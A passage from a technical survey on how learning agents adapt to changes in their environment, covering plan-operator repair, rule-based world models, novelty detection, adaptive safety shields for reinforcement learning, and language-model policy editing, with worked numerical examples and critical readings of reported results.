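A mistake in the written description can look like a change in the world. If the description requires four planks for a tree tap but the environment requires five, an agent with exactly four would try to make one and fail. RAPid-Learn would then train a network to get past the problem, while a person reading the file could change the 4 to a 5.

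### Changes that break no operator

If a finished pogo stick appears beside the agent at the start, every operator still works, so the agent carries out all six stages of the old plan. Balloch classifies this change as a shortcut, and checking each operator's effects can't detect it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that RAPid-Learn handles only changes that stop a plan, and they leave beneficial changes and other harmful ones to future work.

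Harmful changes can go unnoticed too. If a new wall doubles the distance to the trees, "approach" still ends in front of a tree. To notice the change, the agent would also need to predict how many steps each operator takes or how much reward it yields.

RAPid-Learn handles temporary changes better. It always tries the original operator first and runs the stored executor only if that fails, so the agent goes back to breaking trees by hand as soon as that works again. But while the change lasts, every use of the repaired operator begins with a failed attempt. This wastes one step in the grid world, but it would do more harm with a robot that had to drop a glass before changing its grip.

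### Symbols for the new situation

To get rubber from the new kind of tree, the agent had to stand one square away and place the tap between itself and the tree. The planner had no predicate for that position. The network learned the skill anyway because it works from sensor readings, so a missing predicate doesn't prevent this kind of repair. But without the predicate, the planner can't represent when the new skill will work or include it in plans for other goals.

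The method in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns new predicates along with new skills. In one simulated task, a robot fails to pick up a hammer because the drawer containing it is closed. The robot first learns to pull the drawer open by reinforcement learning, where success means reaching a state from which planning works again. It then practises with other objects and learns a predicate that means "the drawer is open". The planner can now open the drawer before the robot needs something from it, which matters if the robot would otherwise arrive with its hands full.

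A method that used the same skill only after a failure succeeded in 68% of tasks like those in training, but in only 1% of tasks with the objects rearranged. With the new predicates, the success rates were 95% and 96%. The robot had learned in a simulator, on tasks people chose to make it fail, and it didn't learn during the tests. The 96% therefore measures robustness to new arrangements, not recovery from an unexpected change.

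The new predicates are neural classifiers, which can become inaccurate even though the predicates look the same in the plan. If the robot later learns to push blocks aside, it may also nudge the drawer into positions that were not in the training data for the "open" classifier. In a block-stacking task, keeping the old classifiers unchanged when the robot learned a new skill reduced the success rate on rearranged tasks from 84% to 47%.

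Another approach is to guess what is missing from the description. The robot in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) does this when it can't find a plan. It hypothesizes about unknown locations, object properties or effects of actions, and plans actions to test each hypothesis. A model that interprets images and text then confirms or rejects each one.

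### More repairs, less to read

After learning to use the axe, RAPid-Learn still has the old description of "break", which doesn't mention an axe, so a person reading the plan would think the agent breaks trees by hand. Correcting the description, as WorldCloner does with its rules about the world, would keep it accurate. Goel and colleagues want to turn their executors into operators but say this is difficult when the executor is a neural network.

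The plan in our example uses eight kinds of operator, including those for approaching objects and selecting items. If the agent has had to learn new ways to break trees, extract rubber and use the crafting table for the pogo stick, three of the eight now depend on networks. As with the skills in NEXUS, a reader knows what each network is for but not how it works. The purpose is slightly less definite here, because an executor may stop when it achieves the effects of the failed operator or of a later one.

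A repair can also cause another failure. The agent's new method for extracting rubber from the new tree left it facing a tree it couldn't break, so the next operator failed and the agent had to learn again. It eventually recovered from both failures, but nothing in the written description of "extract rubber" indicated this side effect.

Engineers could limit this loss of readability by treating each executor as temporary. The agent would keep working with the network while a person watched what it did and wrote an operator to replace the network. For the axe, this would mean adding "holding an axe" to the preconditions of "break" and writing an operator for picking one up. None of these studies measures how long such a rewrite takes. The robot-arm experiments returned every agent to its original state between changes, so they don't show what happens to a plan after five repairs in a row.

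## A rule-based world model that is corrected after a change

RAPid-Learn's agent could learn to use an axe, but its written description of "break" stayed wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, which learns rules that predict what each action will do and corrects them when a prediction fails. A neural network still chooses the actions, so people can read the predicted effects of each action but not why the system chose it.

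### Rules made of intervals

Each rule has three parts: the states it covers, an action, and the effect, which is the difference between the next state and the current one. A rule covers an interval of values for numeric features, such as the agent's position, and a set of values for other features, such as the colour of a key.

Suppose the agent is in column 2 of a grid, facing right, and moves forward to column 3. The algorithm creates a rule for exactly that state, with the effect "column + 1". It then handles each new step in one of four ways:

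- If a rule covers the state and predicts the right effect, nothing changes.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover the state, the algorithm widens its interval. After a successful move from column 5, the rule covers columns 2 to 5.
- If a rule covers the state but predicts the wrong effect, the algorithm splits it. If a ball later blocks the agent in column 4, the old rule keeps columns 2, 3 and 5, and a new rule predicts no movement from column 4.
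- If no rule fits, the algorithm creates one for that exact state.

Widening a rule involves some guesswork, because the new interval includes columns 3 and 4 whether or not the agent has tried them. Widening also makes learning fast. In an empty room, the rules' predictions were nearly perfect after about 2,000 steps.

The features come straight from the simulator. They include the type, colour and position of each object, what the agent is carrying, and whether each door is locked.

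### A door that stops opening

Once the agent performs well, WorldCloner stops training the network and the rules and only compares predictions with results. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row or if predictions keep failing in the same state. As with a failed operator, the mismatch shows which prediction was wrong.

One test uses the key change from NovGrid, after which the blue key opens the door and the yellow one doesn't:

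1. The agent tries the yellow key. The rule predicts that the door will unlock, but nothing happens.
2. A second failure raises the alarm, and WorldCloner turns learning back on.
3. The old rule covers only this exact situation, so splitting it leaves nothing and the algorithm deletes it. A new rule predicts that the yellow key has no effect.
4. WorldCloner generates imagined experience, in which the network picks actions and the rules supply the next states. The door never opens, so the network gradually learns that standing at the door with the yellow key is worth little.
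5. The network tries other actions more often. Eventually the agent brings the blue key to the door, which opens, and the algorithm adds a rule for this.
6. The imagined experience now includes the blue key opening the door, so the network can practise the new solution without more real steps.

The network trains on 60% real and 40% imagined experience. When the imagined share was larger, the agent didn't regain its full performance.

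Step 5 is the bottleneck because the rules can't predict that the blue key will work until the agent has tried it. If the agent had tried that key before the change, it might even have a rule that predicts no effect. Imagined practice would then discourage the agent from trying the key again, which is the one experiment it needs.

### Real steps and policy updates

Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner on three changes in two 8×8 grid worlds from NovGrid. They compared it with PPO, which trained the same kind of policy without a world model, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. The table shows how many real steps and policy updates each method needed to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

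| Change | Measure | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Real steps | 2.25 million | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
| | Policy updates | 2.25 million | 382 million | 1.63 million |
| Lava becomes harmless | Real steps | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| | Policy updates | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 138,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | Real steps | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |
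| | Policy updates | 2.08 million | 756 million | 1.78 million |

Balloch concludes that WorldCloner adapts about as efficiently as a strong neural world model while using a fraction of the policy updates. That conclusion is fair for the deadly lava, but with the new key, DreamerV2 needed only about half as many real steps as WorldCloner. Results also varied widely between runs, so three runs are too few to tell which method is faster.

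The update counts mostly reflect how much imagined practice each method uses. PPO makes 1 update per real step, WorldCloner about 1.7 and DreamerV2 about 720, however the environment changes. The counts therefore seem to measure how many steps of experience, real and imagined, each policy trained on. WorldCloner does save computation, but the tests don't show how DreamerV2 would perform with less imagined practice.

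The comparison with PPO is more informative. WorldCloner needed 44% to 60% as many real steps as PPO, which is good evidence that practising with the rules helps. But it still needed almost a million steps to recover from the new key, even though its rule about the old key was correct after a couple of attempts. For most of that time, a person could have read an accurate rule while the agent behaved badly.

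The harmless lava opened a shortcut that reduced the route from about 18 steps to 6. DreamerV2 didn't find it in 2.5 million steps. Its old route still reached the goal, so it never touched the lava, and its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly. The other two agents found the shortcut through small variations in their behaviour, but both took more than 25,000 steps to react. WorldCloner's rules don't remove this problem, because the agent can't detect that a rule about lava is wrong until it steps on some.

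### When one observation misleads

Balloch acknowledges that the method has no performance guarantees and that the tests cover only discrete, deterministic environments with structured features. A machine with complicated continuous movements would probably need very many rules.

Random outcomes cause a more basic problem. Suppose the lock is sticky, and the right key opens it in 80% of attempts. After a failure, the algorithm deletes the rule that the key works and adds one that it doesn't. After the next success, it does the reverse. Each prediction is therefore a copy of the last outcome, and it is correct with probability

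0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The original rule, left unchanged, would have been right 80% of the time. Imagined practice makes the error worse, because after a single failure every imagined attempt fails too. XCS is less vulnerable to this because it moves a prediction only part of the way towards each new result.

The sticky lock also sets off false alarms, because it fails twice in a row about once every 30 attempts. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 155 attempts, but after an alarm, a single observation would still be enough to change a rule.

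Balloch and colleagues suggest that several rules with the same conditions could represent different outcomes and their probabilities, but their update algorithm has no step for counting how often each outcome occurs. A feature missing from the rules would cause the same problem as real randomness. For example, if the lock worked only when a light was on, and the rules had no feature for the light, the door would seem to open at random.

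Each correction also applies only where the prediction failed. If the agent began to move two squares at a time, a failed prediction in column 2 would lead to a corrected rule for that column, but the old rule would still cover the others. The door is unusually well suited to correction after a single observation because the agent always opens it from the same square. NovGrid includes a change in movement speed and a change that makes actions unreliable, but the WorldCloner tests used neither.

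### Measuring surprise in a neural world model

Neural world models can also detect changes by comparing predictions with observations, but their predictions are rarely exact, so they need a threshold to separate ordinary errors from real changes. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) derive this threshold from the model itself.

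DreamerV2 forms an internal description of each moment from its history and the current image. The detector also asks the model for the description it would form from the history alone, from the image alone, and from neither. If D is the distance between the full description and each of these, it raises an alarm when

D(history alone) > D(neither) − D(image alone)

In a familiar environment, the history predicts the present well, so the left side is small. Suppose it is 0.5, and the right side is 8 − 1 = 7. If the cars in Freeway suddenly became invisible, the history would predict cars that weren't in the image, and the left side might jump to 9. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

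The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment tested, compared with 17% to 43% for an earlier method on four Atari games. When the enemies disappeared from Seaquest, the detector registered the change within 0.2 steps on average. It did much worse when the joints of a simulated four-legged robot became looser or stiffer, taking about 90 to 113 steps. Its surprise scores separated the changed robot from the original barely better than chance.

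A detector can also mistake unfamiliar parts of the old environment for changes. One agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so its model flagged the back of the door as new. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose from 49% to 91%. WorldCloner could make a similar mistake if it had extended a rule to states where the rule was never true. But the failed rule would show the action and its expected effect, whereas a surprise score doesn't show what to repair.

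### Readable concepts in a neural world model

WorldCloner's rules need a list of objects, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Balloch therefore also developed concept bottleneck world models, which modify DreamerV3, a newer version of the neural baseline. Part of the network has to predict named concepts from the image, such as whether a bowl is present. The parts that predict rewards and future images get their information through these concepts.

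For each concept, the network learns one list of numbers for "true" and another for "false". If it gives "a bowl is present" a probability p, it passes on

p × (true list) + (1 − p) × (false list)

An extra list holds information that the named concepts leave out. Training penalises wrong concept predictions and overlap between the extra list and the named concepts. This is meant to limit catastrophic forgetting. If a robot has to pick up a cup instead of a bowl, the concept labels keep returning "bowl" to its old meaning during the new training.

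Balloch first trained the models on demonstrations of 90 tasks in which a robot arm picks up and moves objects. The concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average, but a model could score that well without recognizing rare objects. If wine glasses appeared in only 5% of the images, a model that always answered "no wine glass" would be 95% accurate. Balloch measured this accuracy before the robot's task changed, so it doesn't show whether the predictions stayed accurate afterwards.

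The models then learned one task by reinforcement learning and adapted to a changed version of it. Concept labels helped when the robot had to grasp a different object, or when an object started or stopped blocking its path. They made little difference when only the starting position of the robot or the object changed, probably because no concept described location. The comparison included versions of the same bottleneck without concept labels but not ordinary DreamerV3, so it doesn't show that the bottleneck itself speeds up adaptation.

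These models are less interpretable than WorldCloner because a person can see that the model has detected a bowl, but not what it predicts will happen if the robot pushes the bowl. The models also need concept labels throughout adaptation, which are easy to get in a simulator but laborious to produce elsewhere.

### Rules about fatal mistakes

Nikonova, Xue and Renz, in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, use a much smaller set of rules, which cover only actions that immediately kill the agent. Their system, RDQ, adds these rules to a deep Q-learning agent:

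1. It stores the situations and actions that led to immediate death, described by the direction and distance of nearby objects, and ignores any combination seen fewer than ten times.
2. A program called Popper searches for logical rules that explain the deaths, such as "if a car is close and to the north, don't go up".
3. If the network chooses a forbidden action, RDQ replaces it with a random permitted one.
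4. RDQ also trains the network to imitate a corrected version of its own policy. If the network gives up, left and right probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and going up is forbidden, the target becomes 0, 0.55 and 0.45.

The fourth step is the distillation in the title. It works in the opposite direction to VIPER's, from rules into a network.

The researchers tested RDQ on a road-crossing game with 900 altered levels, in which the cars changed speed or direction. Its performance fell slightly and soon recovered, while that of ordinary deep Q-learning and PPO mostly dropped sharply and didn't recover within 1,000 episodes. Much of this advantage is robustness, because walking into a car is fatal at any speed, so the old rules were still true. On new levels of Super Mario Bros., RDQ's performance fell a long way at first, but it learned faster than the other two agents.

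Waiting for ten examples makes RDQ less sensitive than WorldCloner to a single unlucky result, but RDQ responds to change more crudely. When the reward per episode falls below a preset threshold, it discards the stored deaths and learns new rules, even if most of the old ones still hold. It would also adapt badly if lava became harmless, because the reward wouldn't fall and the rule against stepping on lava would block the only action that could show the rule was out of date.

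People can edit RDQ's rules in a text file while the agent runs. Deleting the lava rule would lift the ban, but the network would still have learned to avoid lava and might need more training before it used the shortcut.

### From readable beliefs to readable choices

RDQ's rules show what the agent will avoid, and WorldCloner's show what it expects, but neither set shows what the agent will do next. After the lock changes, a person can read in the rules that the yellow key no longer works, but can't tell whether the network will send the agent to the blue key or keep sending it back to the door. Someone who knew about the new lock could add a rule for the blue key by hand, so that imagined practice could start before the agent found it. Balloch and colleagues don't test such edits.

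Planning directly with the rules would make the choice easier to trace. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network only to recognise concepts in the first image, such as the positions of the agent, walls and door. Written rules then predict the effects of actions, and an algorithm searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. In one test, a door begins to open and close at every step, crushing anyone in the doorway. Once a person replaces the rules for the door, the system can plan with the new ones without retraining the network. However, the method requires someone to supply complete rules for a deterministic world that the agent can fully observe.

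These repairs all concern what actions do, and WorldCloner assumes that the reward stays the same. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) deals with changing rewards by making the predicted reward depend only on the symbolic part of the model's state. The model can then adapt to a new reward without further interaction if the existing symbols can express it.

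## Safety shields whose model of the environment is updated

A shield blocks or replaces any action whose predicted risk is too high, whereas WorldCloner's rules predict what each action will do but can't stop the network from choosing a dangerous one. If the environment changes but the shield's model of it doesn't, the shield may allow dangerous actions or block safe ones. Researchers have tried several ways to keep shields up to date, and each suits only some kinds of change.

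### How a shield is computed

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a two-lane road. Each time it sets off, there is a 40% chance that a car appears in the far lane. If one does, the robot has a 50% chance of a collision if it continues and a 5% chance if it turns back. If no car appears, the robot always gets across.

To compute a shield, engineers need a finite model, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. They also need a safety requirement, such as "never collide", and a threshold θ for the highest acceptable risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of breaking the requirement within the next h steps. Written in terms of risk, the calculation is

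riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min riskₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A state that breaks the requirement has a risk of 1.

If a car appears, the robot's safest action is turning back, which has a 5% risk. The risk of setting off is therefore 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0%, or 2%. This is below the threshold of 10%, so the shield lets the robot set off. If a car then appears, the shield stops the robot from going on but lets it turn back.

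Suppose ice slows the robot down, so that turning back has a 50% risk and going on has a 60% risk. Setting off would then have a risk of 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, so the shield blocks it. But a robot already in the road has to choose between two actions that are both above the threshold. In such states, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows the safest action and any other action whose risk is within a small margin κ of it. With κ at 1%, the robot has to turn back.

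### What the guarantee assumes

The risk calculation can only be as accurate as the model. If the shield still used the figure of 5% after the road froze, it would calculate a risk of 2% and let the robot set off. The model must also include every possible outcome, because the calculation gives no weight to outcomes missing from the model.

Even a correct model doesn't remove all the danger, because this kind of shield evaluates each decision separately and doesn't add up past risks. A robot that crosses the dry road 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one collision, although the risk of each crossing is well below the threshold.

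The shield can also miss dangers beyond its horizon h. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' simulations, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows that road for 100 steps. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. A shield with a horizon of 100 steps kept the agent on the safe road. No episodes were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

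### When old data hide a new risk

Engineers often don't know the probabilities, so the shield has to estimate them from experience. For simplicity, suppose it estimates the risk of crossing as the share of past crossings that ended in a collision.

The robot has 2 collisions in its first 100 crossings. Then the road freezes, and it has 4 collisions in the next 20. The pooled estimate of collision risk is 6 in 120, or 5%, so a shield with a threshold of 10% still permits the crossing, although the recent rate is 20%. If collisions continue at that rate, the estimate won't reach 10% until the robot has made 80 icy crossings and had 16 collisions. The delay is longer after more dry crossings. After 1,000 with the same 2% risk, the estimate would take 800 icy crossings and 160 collisions to reach 10%.

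If the shield used only the last 20 crossings, its estimate would already be 20% and it would block the next one. A window of five crossings would react to a single collision but be much noisier. On a dry road, about one in ten sets of five crossings includes a collision, so the shield would often block a safe crossing. On an icy road, about a third of these sets include no collision, so it would sometimes permit a dangerous one. With a window of 20, the shield would wrongly block crossings on the dry road less than 1% of the time and wrongly permit them on the icy road about 21% of the time.

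If the shield blocks the crossing, the robot cannot learn that it has become safe, as with RDQ's ban on stepping on lava. The estimate stays at 20% after the ice has melted, until someone resets it or the robot risks crossing.

### Letting old observations fade

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, replace the window with a gradual discount on older observations. For each state and action, their method stores a weight for every possible outcome and estimates an outcome's probability as its weight divided by the total. After each observation, it multiplies all these weights by a number λ below 1, then adds 1 to the weight of the outcome that occurred.

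Choosing λ involves the same compromise as choosing the window length. Suppose the estimated risk has settled at 2%. With λ = 0.9, one collision raises it to about 12%. With λ = 0.99, one collision raises it only to about 3%, and the estimate takes about 59 crossings, on average, to pass 10% after the road freezes.

Pranger and colleagues tested their method on traffic lights, using a shield that can override the light's controller. The shield minimises a long-run average penalty in the estimated model. The penalty is the difference between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue, plus a fixed amount for each override. The shield doesn't use a risk threshold, so it doesn't limit the probability of an accident.

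In the first simulation, the controller switched the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%, and long queues formed. From 1,000 seconds on, the method computed a new shield every 500 seconds. Pranger and colleagues report that the shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They found similar results at six junctions in a model of Helsinki when a blocked highway sent cars onto smaller roads.

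Some of the delay arose because the model was initially small, counting at most three waiting cars per road. When the penalty for overriding the controller was high, the counted imbalance between roads was too small to justify an override. Each update raised the limit to the longest queue observed so far, and after several updates all the shields worked equally well.

These tests are of little help in choosing λ for a dangerous task. Pranger and colleagues set λ to 0.3, which gives the latest outcome about 70% of the weight, and found that other values made little difference. But a mistaken estimate at a traffic light usually makes cars wait longer, whereas a mistaken estimate could make our robot collide with something.

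### More states, longer calculations

Raising the limit on queue length makes the model more accurate but much larger. A model with four roads, up to k cars on each, and two controller commands has 2(k + 1)⁴ states. The table combines state counts from this formula with Pranger and colleagues' computing times.

| Longest queue in the model | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cars | 1,250 | 0.06 seconds |
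| 10 cars | 29,282 | 0.22 seconds |
| 20 cars | 388,962 | 3.0 seconds |
| 30 cars | 1,847,042 | 15.5 seconds |

Waiting 15 seconds for a new shield is acceptable if the shield changes every 500 seconds. But each additional variable multiplies the number of states, a problem called state explosion. A junction with six roads and up to ten cars on each has about 3.5 million states, and a single model of two four-road junctions has about 860 million. Pranger and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a separate shield for each junction, but the shields then don't account for the queues they may cause at the next junction.

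The assumptions about the controller also affect computation time. An earlier method treated the controller as an opponent that might always issue the worst command, and it took 377 seconds for queues of up to eight cars. Pranger and colleagues instead estimate how often the controller issues each command, which reduced the time to 0.12 seconds.

### Preparing shields for new obstacles

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do most of the shield computation before the robot starts, because a moving robot can't wait long for a new shield. The robot moves through an unknown area, and its shield accounts only for the obstacles in a small square around it. The model of how the robot moves stays the same, but the safety requirement changes whenever a new obstacle appears in that square.

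In the coarsest version, a grid divides the square into 400 cells. Any combination of cells could contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per cell instead, as if that cell held the only obstacle. While the robot is moving, their algorithm combines them at each step:

1. Find the cells that contain obstacles, and keep only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow.
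2. Remove any action that could lead to a state where no allowed action is left. Repeat until there are no such actions.

The second step matters because two shields can each rely on an escape route that the other rules out. Suppose the robot is heading for a wall and has to turn left or right to avoid it. A shield for an obstacle on the left would let the robot approach the wall because it can still turn right, and a shield for an obstacle on the right would let it approach because it can still turn left. With both obstacles present, the robot couldn't turn either way, so the algorithm has to stop it earlier.

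An unseen obstacle could also lie just outside the square, so the shield treats everything beyond the edge as blocked. If a new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a later one has a safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot will never hit an obstacle and will always have at least one allowed action. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on risk, but it holds only if the obstacles stay still and the robot's movement errors stay within fixed bounds.

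The method was tested on 70 simulated navigation tasks. Preparing the shields took just over 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest, which had about four times as many cells. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

That may still be too slow. The simulated robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, so a physical robot with the same shield might have to slow down or stop to wait for it. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which doesn't violate the guarantee because a stationary robot doesn't hit anything.

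The prepared shields can handle only limited slipping. At full speed, the robot moves 0.04 units per step, and the model allows for a position error of up to 0.01 along each axis. If a wet floor caused larger errors, the guarantee would no longer hold, and engineers would have to correct the model and prepare all the shields again.

### Inferring friction from recent movements

A slippery floor is the kind of change that Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, set out to handle. Their shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, which combines the outputs of several neural networks:

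predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

The researchers train the networks g on a million steps of experience and then freeze them. During use, the system chooses the numbers b that best fit the robot's observed movements, which takes very little computation. The policy also receives these numbers as inputs, so it can change its behaviour without retraining. The adaptive controllers for the simulated runner likewise change only a few numbers and keep their networks fixed.

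The predictions aren't exact, so the shield needs a safety margin. It gets one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to estimate how large the next one could be. With 100 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, the basic method takes the 99th smallest error as its bound Γ. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the bound.

The shield subtracts 2Γ from the predicted clearance, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong. If the robot is predicted to pass 30 cm outside the danger zone and Γ is 10 cm, 10 cm remain and the shield allows the action. If Γ is 20 cm, the result is −10 cm and the shield rejects the action.

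To save time, the shield checks actions only when the robot is close to danger. The policy then proposes several actions, and the shield picks at random from the safest of those that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the best score.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the allowed failure rate and ε is the share of steps at which no safe action is available. If δ is 2% and ε is 10%, the bound is 11.8%. It therefore gives little protection in conditions where the shield often can't find a safe action. The proof also assumes that prediction errors exceed Γ no more than 2% of the time.

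In the experiments, friction and the other hidden conditions changed only between episodes. If a floor became wet halfway through an episode, the system might fit b to a mixture of dry and wet movements, which would cause the same kind of lag as the pooled collision rate. The shield also didn't apply the conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it was collecting errors.

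The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, with more obstacles than in training and with values for friction, mass, gravity and other properties outside the training range. Combining the shield with an extra safety term in the policy's training gave a consistently good balance of return and safety, even though the competing methods received the true hidden values. The shield checked actions in 7% to 29% of steps, and the combined method increased running time by 5% to 45%.

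The results were less favourable to the shield and the safety term in a further experiment that varied the number of proposed actions. Point, one of the two robots, had to press a button while avoiding hazards. The basic learning method was unsafe in 1.69% of steps. With the shield and the safety term, the rate ranged from 1.58% to 2.43% and was higher than the basic method's in three of four settings. Each result came from only three training runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

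This shield avoids state explosion because it doesn't have to list every state. But it usually looks only one or two steps ahead, which would be far too few to detect the danger on Brorholt and colleagues' risky road.

### Blocking what is merely unknown

Brorholt and colleagues' method learns the model, the shield and the policy at the same time. Engineers must specify which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. The agent counts the outcomes as it learns, and by default the method estimates the probabilities from these counts and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

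With few observations, the method can give only a range for each probability. Suppose the risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes the best case and allows it.

A robust shield can need a lot of data before it allows a safe action. One method for estimating the ranges uses the same statistical result as Hoeffding trees. If we allow a 10% chance of error, 2 collisions in 100 crossings give a range of 2% plus or minus about 12 percentage points. The upper end is about 14%, so a shield with a threshold of 10% would block the crossing. If the collision rate stayed at 2%, the robot would need about 235 crossings before the shield allowed it. The method divides the allowed chance of error among all the uncertain outcomes in the model. With 1,000 uncertain outcomes, the robot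 would need about 775 crossings.

Of the three estimation methods, only this one has a guarantee that holds for a limited amount of data. The default method also produces ranges but is less demanding, and it is certain to find the right probabilities only if the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely.

A robust shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data it needs to learn that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action without a shield check 5% of the time. When they applied the shield to random actions too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The unchecked actions may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road they would sometimes send the robot in front of a car.

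The learned shield worked well when the environment stayed the same. In one simulation, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and about 4% with the learned shield. But the learned shield also reduced the reward more, to about 8, compared with 20 with the true-probability shield and 30 without a shield.

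Assuming the worst doesn't always make the agent safer. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the agent found an imperfect route early. Its estimates for that route became more precise, so the route looked safer than alternatives the agent had barely tried. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route.

"Adaptive" in this method's name refers to learning the probabilities of an environment that doesn't change. The method never gives old observations less weight, so after a real change the ranges could narrow around an outdated value, leaving the shield with a precise but wrong estimate. Discounting old observations, as Pranger and colleagues do, would reduce this problem, but the ranges would have to stay wider because they would rely on less data.

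The table shows how the four methods would cope with three changes to a robot's surroundings.

| Method | The floor becomes slippery | A new fixed obstacle appears | An action has an outcome missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranger and colleagues | Updates the probabilities as old data fade | Someone must edit the model | Someone must edit the model |
| Corsi and colleagues | Safe only within the preset error limits | Combines prepared shields | No guarantee |
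| Kwon and colleagues | Fits new values of b | Works if the robot can sense the obstacle | Works only if the networks can represent the outcome |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Updates the probabilities, but old data remain | Someone must change the safety requirement | Someone must edit the model |

### A policy trained under another shield

Updating a shield can also make the policy perform worse. Suppose the robot has learned to cross at one place, and a new shield blocks that crossing. The robot has to take its next-best action, but it may have tried that action only a few times, so its estimate of that action's value could be badly wrong. The new shield affects the policy in the same way as a change in the environment, even if the road is the same.

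In three of Brorholt and colleagues' five environments, the reward fell after the first shield update and recovered as the policy learned to work with the new shield. Updating more often didn't reliably help. In a task where the agent has to get past a predator, updates every 250 episodes led to a final reward of −10.7, with 9.7% of episodes unsafe. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the reward was 6.1 and 4% of episodes were unsafe. In the gravity task, the more frequent updates eliminated unsafe episodes but reduced the reward from 12.9 to −2.3.

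A looser shield could cause the opposite problem. If the old shield blocked a dangerous action throughout training, the policy may never have learned to avoid it. If an update then wrongly allowed that action, neither the policy nor the shield would protect the robot.

The shield also depends on the policy when the shield's model includes the policy. Pranger and colleagues' model estimates how often the controller issues each command, so retraining the controller would make those estimates out of date even if the traffic stayed the same.

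### What a person can read in a shield

A shield makes the limits on an agent's actions readable, but not the reasons for its choices. A log could show that the shield stopped the robot from crossing because the estimated risk was 20% and the limit was 10%. It wouldn't show why the network selected crossing, or why it ranked one permitted action above another.

Even the limits can be hard to check. A person can read the risks for our road crossing, but not a table for 1.8 million traffic states. Kwon and colleagues' system must keep a certain distance from obstacles, which is easy to understand, but neural networks make the prediction behind each decision.

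Each update can change which actions the shield allows. An engineer could compare the old and new shields and review only the states where they differ. This might be practical for a shield that changes once a week, but Corsi and colleagues' robot may need a new shield at every step, so people would have to check the update method and its assumptions instead of each shield.

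## Policies rewritten by language models

Several of the repairs described so far needed a person to add a missing outcome to a shield's model, a missing step to a plan or a missing predicate to a rule. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, can now draft such edits. In the systems below, the language model works only between episodes. The policy is still a set of rules or a program, and it chooses actions without calling the language model. People can therefore read the policy, but they can't trace why the language model changed it, so it matters a lot how they check each change.

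Researchers have tried making small edits with a test after each one, and they have tried revising a whole program at once.

### An edit for closed cabinets

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes small edits to a policy kept in a knowledge base, a file with separate sections for predicates, facts about objects, the preconditions and effects of actions, policy rules, recovery rules and goals. In the household simulator ALFWorld, which describes rooms and objects in text, an ordinary program checks the policy rules in order of priority and follows the first one that applies.

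Suppose the agent has to put a cup in a cabinet. It carries the cup there, but the cabinet is closed, and the agent keeps trying to put the cup in. Kintsugi repairs the policy as follows:

1. Run the policy and record what went wrong.
2. Have a language model read the record and decide which section of the knowledge base is at fault.
3. Have it propose a typed edit. This names an operation from a fixed list, such as "add a rule" or "change a threshold", and supplies the content in a set format.
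4. Check the format with an ordinary program. A rule that mentions a predicate or action that doesn't exist fails here.
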